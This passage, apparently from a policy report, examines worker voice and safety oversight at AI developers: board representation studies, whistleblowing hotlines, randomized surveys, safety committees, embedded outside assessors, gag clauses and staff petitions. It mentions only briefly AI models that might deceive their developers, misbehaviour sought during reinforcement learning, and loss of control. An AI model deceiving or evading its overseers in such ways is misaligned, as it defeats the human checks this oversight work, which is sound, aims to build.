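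Its most useful lesson for AI staff is probably about formal bodies that have little effect in practice. A developer's safety committee may have a good charter but rarely meet, or meet but never receive a reply. The buyers got results by requiring evidence of each meeting and risk assessment, usually within three days. A developer's board could require the same of its own managers.

### Staff representatives on company boards

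Some European laws let employees elect members of the company's board. In Germany, they elect members of the supervisory board, which is directly involved in large investments and appoints and can dismiss the executives who run the company. In 1979 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted that workers with this kind of power would start "eating it up", taking the company's assets for themselves and scaring off investors.

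A change in German law provided a good test of the effects of giving workers seats on company boards. Stock corporations formed before 10 August 1994 had to give workers a third of the supervisory board's seats, while those formed later had to do so only if they had more than 500 employees. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) compared companies formed within two years on either side of the change.

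Staff representation made little difference to pay. The estimated gain ranged from 0.4% to 2.3%, too small to distinguish from zero, and the main comparisons ruled out a gain larger than about 4%. Contrary to Jensen and Meckling's fear, companies with staff representatives did not invest less, and they seem to have built up somewhat more capital. Their output per worker was 2% to 8% higher, although this estimate is less certain than the result for pay.

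In Finland, a 1991 law gave staff at companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation on boards or advisory councils. In *Voice at Work*, Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2025) compared how these companies and smaller ones changed after the law took effect. The companies covered by the law became more productive and dismissed fewer people, but their employees were no less likely to quit. This counts against the idea, drawn from Hirschman, that people with a voice at work have less need to leave. A council might therefore improve decisions at an AI developer without making safety staff less likely to resign.

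Harju and colleagues found at most small improvements in other aspects of job quality. Their comparison depends on larger and smaller companies being otherwise alike, which is a strong assumption during Finland's deep recession of the early 1990s.

In *A Seat at the Table*, Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke (2025) studied a 2015 change that required staff representatives on the boards of French companies with more than 1,000 employees. Jäger and Schoefer (2026) write in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* that the French findings resemble those from Germany and Finland, although French labour relations are much more hostile. Jäger, Schoefer and a colleague had earlier examined ten major reforms across 14 European democracies and found no clear effect on wages or economic growth, but the national figures were too imprecise to rule out moderate effects.

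Jäger and Schoefer offer several reasons why staff representatives on company boards have small effects. Shareholders can nearly always outvote them, many European companies already consult their staff informally, and unions and labour law deal with many of the problems the representatives might otherwise raise. Only the first reason obviously applies to an American AI developer without a union. A staff representative on its board might therefore have more effect than one in Germany, if the other directors listened.

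A minority of staff seats on an AI developer's board is unlikely to change a launch that the other directors support. There is also little evidence that a few elected directors would frighten away investors. However, none of these studies measured safety, and pay may be a poor guide to it. German unions usually negotiate pay outside the boardroom, so worker representatives may have had little reason to raise it there. A representative who learned that managers had skipped a test for biological risks could be useful even if she were outvoted, because she would know something the other directors didn't.

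### Speaking up in hospitals and teams

A committee or a seat on the board helps only if people tell their representatives what they know. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson, who studies how teams learn, compared eight hospital units. Those whose members rated their leaders and teamwork more highly had more recorded medication errors, though she had expected well-led teams to make fewer. Interviews suggested that nurses in these units were more willing to admit mistakes, and that nurses in some other units hid theirs for fear of blame.

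Edmondson developed the idea of "psychological safety", a team's shared belief that its members can safely take interpersonal risks, such as admitting an error or questioning the boss. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), she studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety were more likely to ask for help, discuss mistakes and seek feedback, and teams that did these things more tended to perform better.

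Neither study can establish causation. Eight units is a very small sample, and teams that already perform well may feel safer because they have less to hide. But the hospital study is closer to AI safety than most research on accidents, because the nurses' mistakes harmed patients rather than the nurses themselves.

Psychological safety within a team also has limits that matter at AI developers. A researcher may be comfortable telling her team that a model failed a test but still have good reason to fear what an executive will do if she insists on delaying the launch, because even a supportive team leader can't protect her from someone who can dismiss them both.

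### Do company hotlines work?

Many companies give employees a hotline, by telephone or online, for reporting misconduct. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), analysed more than a million reports from a firm that runs these hotlines for American companies. Companies whose employees used the hotlines more later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in settlements.

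A company that receives many hotline complaints may be healthier than one that receives almost none, probably because managers can fix problems before they reach court. But well-run companies may both encourage complaints and break fewer laws, in which case the hotline prevents fewer lawsuits than it appears to. Lawsuits are also a limited measure of harm, especially for dangers that are not yet illegal.

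For *Paper versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes contacted the hotlines of nearly 250 companies with inquiries about alleged misconduct. About a fifth had some obstacle that made reporting harder. His method could show whether someone trying to make a report got through, but not whether the company would have investigated a real complaint fairly or protected the person who made it.

An AI developer's board could cheaply run a field experiment of its own by having an outside firm submit a few realistic reports through the anonymous channel that California requires of large developers. Only one or two directors would know in advance. The board would learn whether the system accepted reports without a company login, how soon somebody replied, and whether the warning reached the board with its meaning intact. Test reports might waste investigators' time, so the board would have to keep them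 few and quickly reveal that they were tests.

### A survey that protects the people who answer

Hotline records leave out everyone too frightened to report. Laura Boudreau, Sylvain Chassang, Ada González-Torres and Rachel Heath addressed this problem in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), an experiment at a large Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. They surveyed workers by telephone and told some of them that the computer would record a random share of answers as complaints, whatever the workers had said. A manager who saw a complaint against him then couldn't know whether the worker had made it.

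Under ordinary questioning, 1.5% of workers reported physical harassment. With the random complaints, and after the researchers corrected for them, the figure almost quadrupled to nearly 6%. Reports of sexual harassment rose by a similar factor from 1.8%, and those of threats rose by 45% from 9.9%. Neither building rapport with workers before the questions nor leaving their team out of the record made a clear difference. A promise of anonymity may therefore reassure people less than being able to see why nobody can blame them.

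As an invented example, suppose an AI developer asks 100 safety staff whether a manager has pressed them to soften a finding in the past year. The truthful answer is "yes" for 10 of them and "no" for 90. The computer keeps every "yes" and changes a random 20% of the "no" answers to "yes".

| | Recorded as "yes" | Recorded as "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered "yes" | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Answered "no" | 18 | 72 | 90 |
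| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

Only 10 of the 28 people recorded as "yes" gave that answer, so if managers obtained the records and picked one of the 28, they would have a 36% chance of finding someone who had complained. But the company can still calculate the true percentage of people who complained. It takes the 28% recorded as "yes" and subtracts the 20% that would appear even if nobody had complained. It then divides the remaining 8% by 0.8, the share of "no" answers that the computer leaves unchanged, to get 10%.

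If the company had asked directly and half of the 10 had been too afraid to answer honestly, it would have found only 5%. Older survey methods tell respondents to toss a coin and say "yes" if it lands on heads, but a frightened respondent can ignore the coin and say "no". When the computer adds the false complaints, respondents can't prevent them, so there are always enough to hide the real ones.

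The computer will not change exactly 18 answers every time, so with 100 respondents the estimate could easily fall anywhere between about 1% and 19%. With 1,000 respondents and the same true rate, the range would narrow to about 7% to 13%. This is a serious limitation for safety teams, since Glass.ai estimated that even Anthropic had only 119 safety staff. Changing 10% of the "no" answers instead of 20% would make the estimate more precise, but more than half of the people recorded as "yes" would then be real complainants.

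Repeating the survey can also weaken the protection. If the computer changes answers independently each time, someone who always says "no" has less than a 1% chance of being recorded as a "yes" three times in a row. A manager who could link the three surveys would therefore have good reason to suspect that anyone recorded as a "yes" every time had really said "yes". To prevent this, an outside organisation should hold the individual records and give the company only totals.

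The Bangladeshi experiment had no independent record of who had been harassed. The researchers reasonably interpreted the extra reports as truthful, but the same protection could also make false accusations safer to make. At an AI developer, a high number of reports would be a reason to investigate but would not prove that any particular manager had done something wrong.

A survey of AI staff should use this method only for questions that people may be afraid to answer truthfully. Few would be afraid to say whether they know how to contact the board or an outside regulator, so the company can ask that directly. Saying that they expect retaliation or have already withheld a concern is riskier. Boeing's 2016 survey shows why both kinds of question matter. Nearly all the respondents knew how to report undue pressure, but many of the engineers who approved designs said they had experienced it.

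### From injured workers to harmed outsiders

The coal mine results don't show that a union at an AI developer would put public safety first. A miner who reports a weak roof is protecting herself and her coworkers, while a safety researcher who reports that a model could help someone make a virus is mostly protecting strangers. If her report delays the launch, she and her colleagues may also lose money on their shares.

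Even people at personal risk don't always make safety a priority. Union officials told Morantz that younger miners, who often came from families with no experience of mining disasters, showed little interest in it. One said it had become "very difficult to organize on safety issues". Staff at AI developers, whose own lives are in no special danger, may be even harder to organise around safety, although some AI researchers believe that advanced models threaten everyone, including the researchers themselves.

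Specialists can also disagree more easily about AI risks than about many workplace hazards. A factory committee can see a blocked fire exit, but it takes judgment to assess whether a model is likely to deceive its developer next year, and elected representatives may know less about this than the managers they question. A professional section of safety researchers would have more expertise, but the studies of unions and worker committees provide little direct evidence about how it would perform.

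Researchers may never be able to measure how staff representation affects the worst outcomes. Suppose that a developer without representation causes a catastrophe once every 50 years on average, and that representation halves the risk. If five developers had it and five did not, the expected number of catastrophes over ten years would be 0.5 in the first group and one in the second. Researchers could not distinguish that difference from chance, and waiting for a larger sample would mean accepting more catastrophes.

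Developers and outside assessors will have to measure earlier steps instead, such as how many planned tests a team finished before a launch or how long a warning went unanswered. Boudreau's safety checklist did something similar for factory fires, which were too rare to count. These measures can mislead if managers aim at them, for example by planning fewer tests so that teams can finish them all.

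The finding that better channels bring managers more information is the most likely to apply to AI developers. It doesn't depend on who would get hurt, and it appears in both the Bangladeshi trial and Edmondson's hospital units. The size of the reduction in mining deaths is much less likely to carry over, because it came from a union with decades of experience, a contract that let the union close part of a mine, and regular visits by government inspectors.

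In Bangladesh, clothing companies put pressure on their suppliers when the state did not. Banks, hospitals and government departments that buy AI services could similarly make a working safety committee a condition of their contracts. They would need to agree on what counted as working, and a developer whose model they could not easily replace might refuse. But they could start by asking for the kind of evidence the clothing companies demanded, such as committee minutes and a record of what managers did about the committee's warnings.

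## Company documents: safety bodies and reporting rules at AI developers

AI developers mostly write the rules for their own safety bodies, choose the members and decide how much to publish about them. Clothing factories in Bangladesh, by contrast, had to send their foreign buyers proof that their safety committees had met. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't elect anyone to their company's main safety bodies, though they can report concerns to some of them.

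### OpenAI's committees

OpenAI's most powerful safety body is the Safety and Security Committee. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, and that board appoints its members. Sam Altman sat on the committee when OpenAI created it in May 2024, but he left that September when the company made it independent. Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reported that, after this change, the committee could delay a model's release until the model met safety criteria.

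According to Fortune (2025), regulators in California and Delaware made oversight by the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, a key part of the October 2025 agreements that let OpenAI adopt a new business structure. OpenAI's executives therefore can't quietly abolish the committee. But the states don't approve individual models, unlike the nuclear regulator, which decided whether each Millstone reactor could restart.

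In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the committee. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Choosing someone with this view suggests that the board did not want a compliant committee. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano also observes meetings of the commercial company's board, without a vote.

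The Safety Advisory Group works below the Safety and Security Committee and has much less power. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, company leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms. The group reviews test results and recommends safeguards. Leaders can reject its advice or decide without it, and the committee oversees their decisions. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, which lets them see when leaders haven't followed the recommendation.

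The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 addressed their open letter to both bodies and to a Mission Advisory Council, whose membership and powers are much less clear from public documents. According to Financial Express, the letter said that one of them, Mikita Balesni, had coordinated with board members and executives on his work to keep models open to monitoring, and that they had supported it. So a researcher at OpenAI can reach a director, but that access did not prevent Balesni's dismissal. OpenAI said it had dismissed the three for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns.

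### Anthropic's trust and Google DeepMind's councils

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees own no shares in the company but can elect some of its directors. Anthropic planned for them to elect one director in five at first and eventually a majority. Anthropic chose the first trustees, who included Christiano, and the trustees choose their successors.

The Trust has no direct say over a launch. It could replace the directors it elected if they allowed a dangerous one, but probably too late to affect that model. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic described this as a failsafe, because the arrangement was experimental and might work badly. The precaution is reasonable, but it leaves the final decision with people who may profit from a faster launch.

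Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its framework for catastrophic risks. Under the October 2024 version, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided whether a model's safety assessment was good enough to proceed with training or release. Staff could report suspected breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously, and reports about the officer's own conduct could go to the board.

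Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took the post that month. He had the standing and knowledge to win an argument with other executives. But NASA gave technical authority to people outside the projects they checked, whereas Kaplan was helping to lead the research whose risks he had to judge.

Google DeepMind relies on councils of senior staff, including a Responsibility and Safety Council and an AGI Safety Council led by co-founder Shane Legg. The 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework requires a response plan when a model reaches a warning threshold, and one of these councils or a Google compliance body must review and approve the plan. The framework doesn't reserve any seats for staff-elected representatives.

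### Rules for reporting a concern

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. Anthropic made several promises about reporting in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Google's general code of conduct also applies to DeepMind.

| | OpenAI's policy (2024) | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2024) | Google's code of conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff can report | Suspected breaches of law or company policy, including the Preparedness Framework | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Suspected breaches of law, the code or company policy |
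| Anonymity | A hotline takes anonymous reports | Staff can report anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer | A helpline takes anonymous reports |
| Going outside | Staff can report to government agencies | Anthropic will not use nondisparagement clauses to stop people raising safety concerns publicly | Staff can report breaches of law to government agencies |
| Retaliation | Forbidden | Anthropic promises to protect people who report | Forbidden |

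All three documents mainly cover broken rules, so they have much the same gap as American whistleblower law. A researcher who thinks a new model design will make dangerous behaviour harder to spot may have no breach to report. She can still argue against the design, but the company has not promised to investigate her objection as it would a breach. Californian law now requires large developers to have an anonymous channel for reporting certain dangers as well as breaches, though only some staff can use it.

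None of the three gives staff general permission to show confidential results to an outside assessor or a journalist. The company's own staff or people it hires also decide whether a report has merit.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. In July 2025 it found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and only after the press exposed its nondisparagement terms. The index gave Anthropic a C+ overall, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-. In December it raised OpenAI to C+ and Google DeepMind to C. These grades cover all of a company's safety practices, so they are a weak measure of how it handles whistleblowing. An outsider can grade a policy's wording fairly easily, but would need to see cases to judge whether the company follows it.

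### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, people who joined OpenAI signed paperwork that required them to agree to a "general release" within 60 days of leaving. If they didn't, they lost even the equity they had already earned. A new employee could easily have assumed that a release meant only giving up legal claims against the company. But the document OpenAI gave departing employees also contained a lifelong nondisparagement clause and barred them from revealing that they had agreed to it.

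Refusing to sign could therefore cost a former employee most of what she had earned at OpenAI. Even if she signed, her equity wasn't fully protected, because OpenAI controlled who could take part in the sales where former staff turned it into cash. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and expected to lose his equity.

OpenAI dropped the terms within days after journalist Kelsey Piper revealed them in Vox, and told former staff it would not hold them to the clause. That August, Altman said the company had removed the clauses in May so that staff could "raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

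Anthropic had also used nondisparagement clauses in some severance agreements. In July 2024 it admitted this and said it would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

### The lifelong clause at Google DeepMind

Some contracts at Google DeepMind in London went further in one respect, because staff accepted a lifelong ban on criticising Google while they still worked there, not in exchange for something when they left. On 21 October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had resigned over Google's military work, told the BBC that she was "not allowed to criticise Google for the duration of my life". IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also just quit, posted the clause online the same day. It came from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024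 and, he said, had no exception for protected whistleblowing.

Current staff then checked their own contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984". They wanted Google to delete the clause from existing contracts as well as new ones. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* quotes one employee as saying staff disclosures are often the only way the public learns about AI's harms.

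On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. A spokesperson said on 3 November that new hires' contracts no longer restricted criticism after they left, and that Google had always encouraged open dialogue about safety. Existing contracts stayed the same, but by 1 December Google was looking to amend those too, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026).

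The clause can't override British whistleblower law, but much of what a former researcher might want to say would not qualify for protection. She might think, for example, that Google's military contracts are immoral or that the company releases models too quickly. The wording of her contract matters a great deal for such criticism. The executive's statement would probably help her if Google sued, but an amended contract would give her much more certainty.

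Companies can legitimately restrict what former staff say to protect trade secrets, and someone who accepts a settlement can fairly promise not to attack the company that paid it. But confidentiality agreements already cover trade secrets, and defamation law covers damaging falsehoods, so adding a lifelong ban on criticism mainly restricts opinions and true statements that reveal nothing confidential.

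Kirsch said he had challenged the clause in a formal internal disclosure in September and that nothing changed. Google responded nine days after he and Liguori went public. It may already have been considering the change, but both Google and OpenAI altered their terms only after people outside the companies could read them.

### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place outside assessors inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same and to give the assessors "employee-like access". On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that the accord called for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

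OpenAI already had a board committee, so the accord's main new requirement for it was outside assessment. But the accord required less than Altman had promised, because it didn't require assessors to have the same access as employees.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR had started work at the company. Anthropic said that assessors should not own shares in the company they assess. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic has three tiers of assessor, and METR is the only one in the top tier. Assessors in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

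On 5 November METR published an assessment of how Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessment raised concern about how close developers were to automating the building of more powerful models, and led some people to call for new regulation. Its publication is a fairly good sign of independence, since few companies would choose to publish such a report shortly before a stock market listing.

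OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's assessors. The terms for Apollo and Transluce differ considerably from METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
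| Access | Tools and systems broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety cases |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
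| Publication | No prior approval; limited redactions | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

Anthropic can remove customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture from METR's reports, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publicly say what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removals.

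At OpenAI, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but it had proposed a much broader survey. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi thought this looked much like contract work. He welcomed the programme overall, but noted that none of the four would check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

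### Does OpenAI's programme keep Altman's promise?

OpenAI's programme falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees.

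OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. The company also has reason to start small, because information could leak and it has never managed such a programme before.

The restrictions on talking to staff may matter more than those on models. An engineer might tell Apollo, for example, that managers stopped a test early. Under the terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the test's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but also lets the company keep a true account out of the report if there is no written record.

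The researcher who loses her job for emailing a virus test result to an outside assessor without permission would have different options under the two arrangements. At Anthropic, she could presumably show the result to METR's staff in the building, because the company encourages employees to treat them like colleagues who work on alignment. At OpenAI, if she were not on Apollo's approved list, Apollo would have to tell the company before discussing the result with her, so she could not get a confidential second opinion before her managers found out.

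Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of what assessors examine. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the article's criticism. The article also points to a limit that better access would not remove: the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent only six days on site and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

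### Who can change the rules

Bodies that management appoints can see information that an outside regulator or an informal staff group could not. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's full findings, including findings about internal-only models, which the public will never read. Anthropic makes a similar case for METR, arguing that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Executives may also be franker with people they chose and trust.

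But the same executives can usually change the arrangement. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce any further access it requests and whether to invite it back in 2027. An assessor that wants a longer and better second visit has some reason to be tactful during the first. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) builds on several earlier joint projects with OpenAI, which give the team useful experience but also a relationship to protect. Internal teams are even easier to remove. OpenAI dissolved its Mission Alignment team and, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, moved its seven employees elsewhere.

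Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. The comparison fits the daily work well, but Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank can't send its inspectors away. Anthropic would, however, have to explain why it was ending the access so soon after publicly promising it. OpenAI now faces similar bad publicity for offering less than Altman pledged, and so far it has been willing to accept that.

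Developers could make these bodies harder to control without giving up their advantages. They could guarantee assessors access for several years and let staff elect one member of the committee that hears disputes. OpenAI has taken a small step in this direction by letting Transluce go to the Safety and Security Committee when the two disagree about access. Transluce has also said it will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI declined, so outsiders will be able to see how often the company refused.

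## The record at AI developers: petitions, resignations and dismissals

Employees who disagree with an AI developer's plans have rarely had a formal body that could decide the matter. Instead they have signed petitions, threatened to leave or resigned, and several have lost their jobs after raising objections.

### Google, 2018 to 2021

In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to end the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. They also asked for a policy that Google would never build warfare technology. Google replied that its software flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses only. About a dozen employees resigned.

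In June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. Pichai then published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons but allowed other military work. Google could give up the contract with little immediate loss, since it was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, though managers had hoped for much more later. The company also had reason to accommodate its AI engineers, who were hard to replace.

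Project Maven continued without Google. By 2026 it was using a model made by Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70*. The petitioners had won a ban on weapons in Google's principles, but the company could change those principles without consulting them. It removed the ban in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead the development of AI.

Staff had less success when they protested about a colleague. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI team, co-wrote a paper in 2020 on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they pick up from training text. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names, saying the paper ignored recent work on reducing these problems. She set conditions for staying and offered to agree on a leaving date if Google refused them. Google said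 it was accepting her resignation immediately, but she says it fired her.

More than 2,600 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Pichai apologised for the distrust Gebru's departure had caused, and Google later changed how it reviewed research and handled sensitive departures, but did not take her back. In February 2021 it also dismissed Mitchell, who had been searching her work email for evidence of how managers had treated Gebru. Google said Mitchell had moved confidential documents and colleagues' private data out of the company.

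The two petitions had similar numbers of signatures, but the Maven petitioners objected to work that Google needed engineers to do. The company could keep building language models without its ethics team.

### OpenAI's staff against its board, November 2023

In the most successful collective action at any AI developer, OpenAI employees defended their chief executive against the directors responsible for holding him to the company's mission. OpenAI was a non-profit that controlled a commercial company. Its directors' duty was to the mission of making AGI benefit humanity, and investors could not remove them.

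On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Greg Brockman, whom they had removed as the board's chair, resigned the same day. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and other shareholders pressed the directors all weekend to take Altman back. The directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group.

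On Monday more than 500 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter to the board, threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless all the directors resigned and OpenAI reinstated him and Brockman. The number of signatories soon passed 700. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left the board. Adam D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him.

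The staff didn't get everything they wanted. One of the old directors kept his seat, and Altman at first stayed off the board and accepted an outside inquiry. WilmerHale, the law firm that ran the inquiry, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety. Altman then rejoined the board.

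Carrying out a threat to quit is usually expensive, but it would have cost the signers very little because Microsoft's chief technology officer publicly offered OpenAI's employees jobs at matching pay. They risked more by doing nothing. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points out that the company's commercial prospects meant employees' equity would be worth millions of dollars. Investors were also preparing to buy staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and that sale might never have happened if the company had collapsed.

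The number of signers also mattered because, if nine in ten employees had left, the directors would have kept control of an almost empty company. People who refused to sign were also conspicuous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the Superalignment team, refused, and thezvi's *OpenAI #8* lists that refusal first in a summary of the events that ended in his dismissal five months later.

Money doesn't fully explain why employees signed the letter. The directors had asked staff to accept a drastic decision without giving a reason, and the letter accused them of telling managers that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. In 2024 Toner said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had given it inaccurate accounts of OpenAI's safety processes. OpenAI's new chair responded by citing WilmerHale's findings. If the directors had made their case to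 staff in November 2023, fewer people might have signed.

This board had the most formal power of any safety body described so far at an AI developer, because it could dismiss the chief executive on its own authority. It did so, but had to reverse the decision within five days because the staff, the investors and Microsoft, which was ready to hire everyone, opposed it. A body that can overrule management therefore needs the trust of enough employees to survive using that power. Safety staff who hope to copy the employees' threat to leave would have to persuade most of their colleagues, probably without an offer from Microsoft and against the interests of anyone holding shares.

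### Aschenbrenner and the "Right to Warn", 2024

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information, The Decoder reported. Aschenbrenner disputes this. He says he wrote a memo on what he saw as OpenAI's poor security and sent it to the board after a serious incident, and that the company reprimanded him for doing so. He says OpenAI dismissed him over a brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers, and that the document contained nothing confidential. He also says the company told him it would not have fired him without the memo. OpenAI has said that the security concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

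Two months later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that, until governments oversee AI companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, and that confidentiality agreements stop them from doing so. According to Stars and Stripes (2024), they also warned that the companies have "strong financial incentives" to limit oversight.

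The signers asked developers for four commitments:

1. Not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks.
2. To create an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. To support a culture of open criticism.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signers had almost no bargaining power, because most had already left their companies and the four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. But their timing was good, because OpenAI had dropped its nondisparagement terms weeks before. OpenAI said it agreed that rigorous debate was needed and that it already had an anonymous hotline.

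That October it published its Raising Concerns Policy, and in 2025 California enacted SB 53, which protects some reports of dangers that break no law. The signers had therefore won much of what the first two commitments asked for, at least formally. Developers have not accepted the fourth, which would let employees decide when to reveal a secret. A company could reasonably fear that someone would reveal how to build or steal a dangerous model, though the signers wanted publication to remain a last resort.

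### Letters about military contracts, 2026

The next letters tried to unite staff at rival companies. In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to remove limits on military use of its models. Anthropic refused to allow their use in autonomous "kill chains", in which software selects and attacks targets without a person's approval, because it thought the models were too unreliable. It also refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans.

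Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their own leaders to refuse the same uses. They feared that the Pentagon would play the companies off against one another. If every developer had refused, none would have lost the contract to a less scrupulous rival. Scott Alexander's proposal for joint action over looped transformers follows the same logic.

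The Pentagon still ended its contract with Anthropic and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which the Center for AI Safety says permits autonomous kill chains. OpenAI said it had kept firm limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, though the limit on weapons depended partly on what existing law and Pentagon policy required. In April, hundreds of Google employees asked CEO Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work, but Google made an agreement for such work anyway. Some Google DeepMind staff turned to a union campaign.

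The demand resembled the one over Project Maven, but the companies had far more to lose in 2026. The government had shown that it would punish a developer for refusing, and another developer was ready to take its place. The signers had also asked their employers for solidarity without saying what they would do if their employers refused.

### "Pacing the Frontier" and Jacob Coxon

By the summer of 2026, staff were appealing to the government as well as to their employers, most prominently in "Pacing the Frontier", a letter about controlling the pace of automated AI research.

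When the letter had 1,134 signatures, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter of the signers were anonymous. Jasmine Wang, one of the safety researchers OpenAI later dismissed, counted 1,386 signers and guessed that they made up 8% to 10% of all employees at the leading developers (thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

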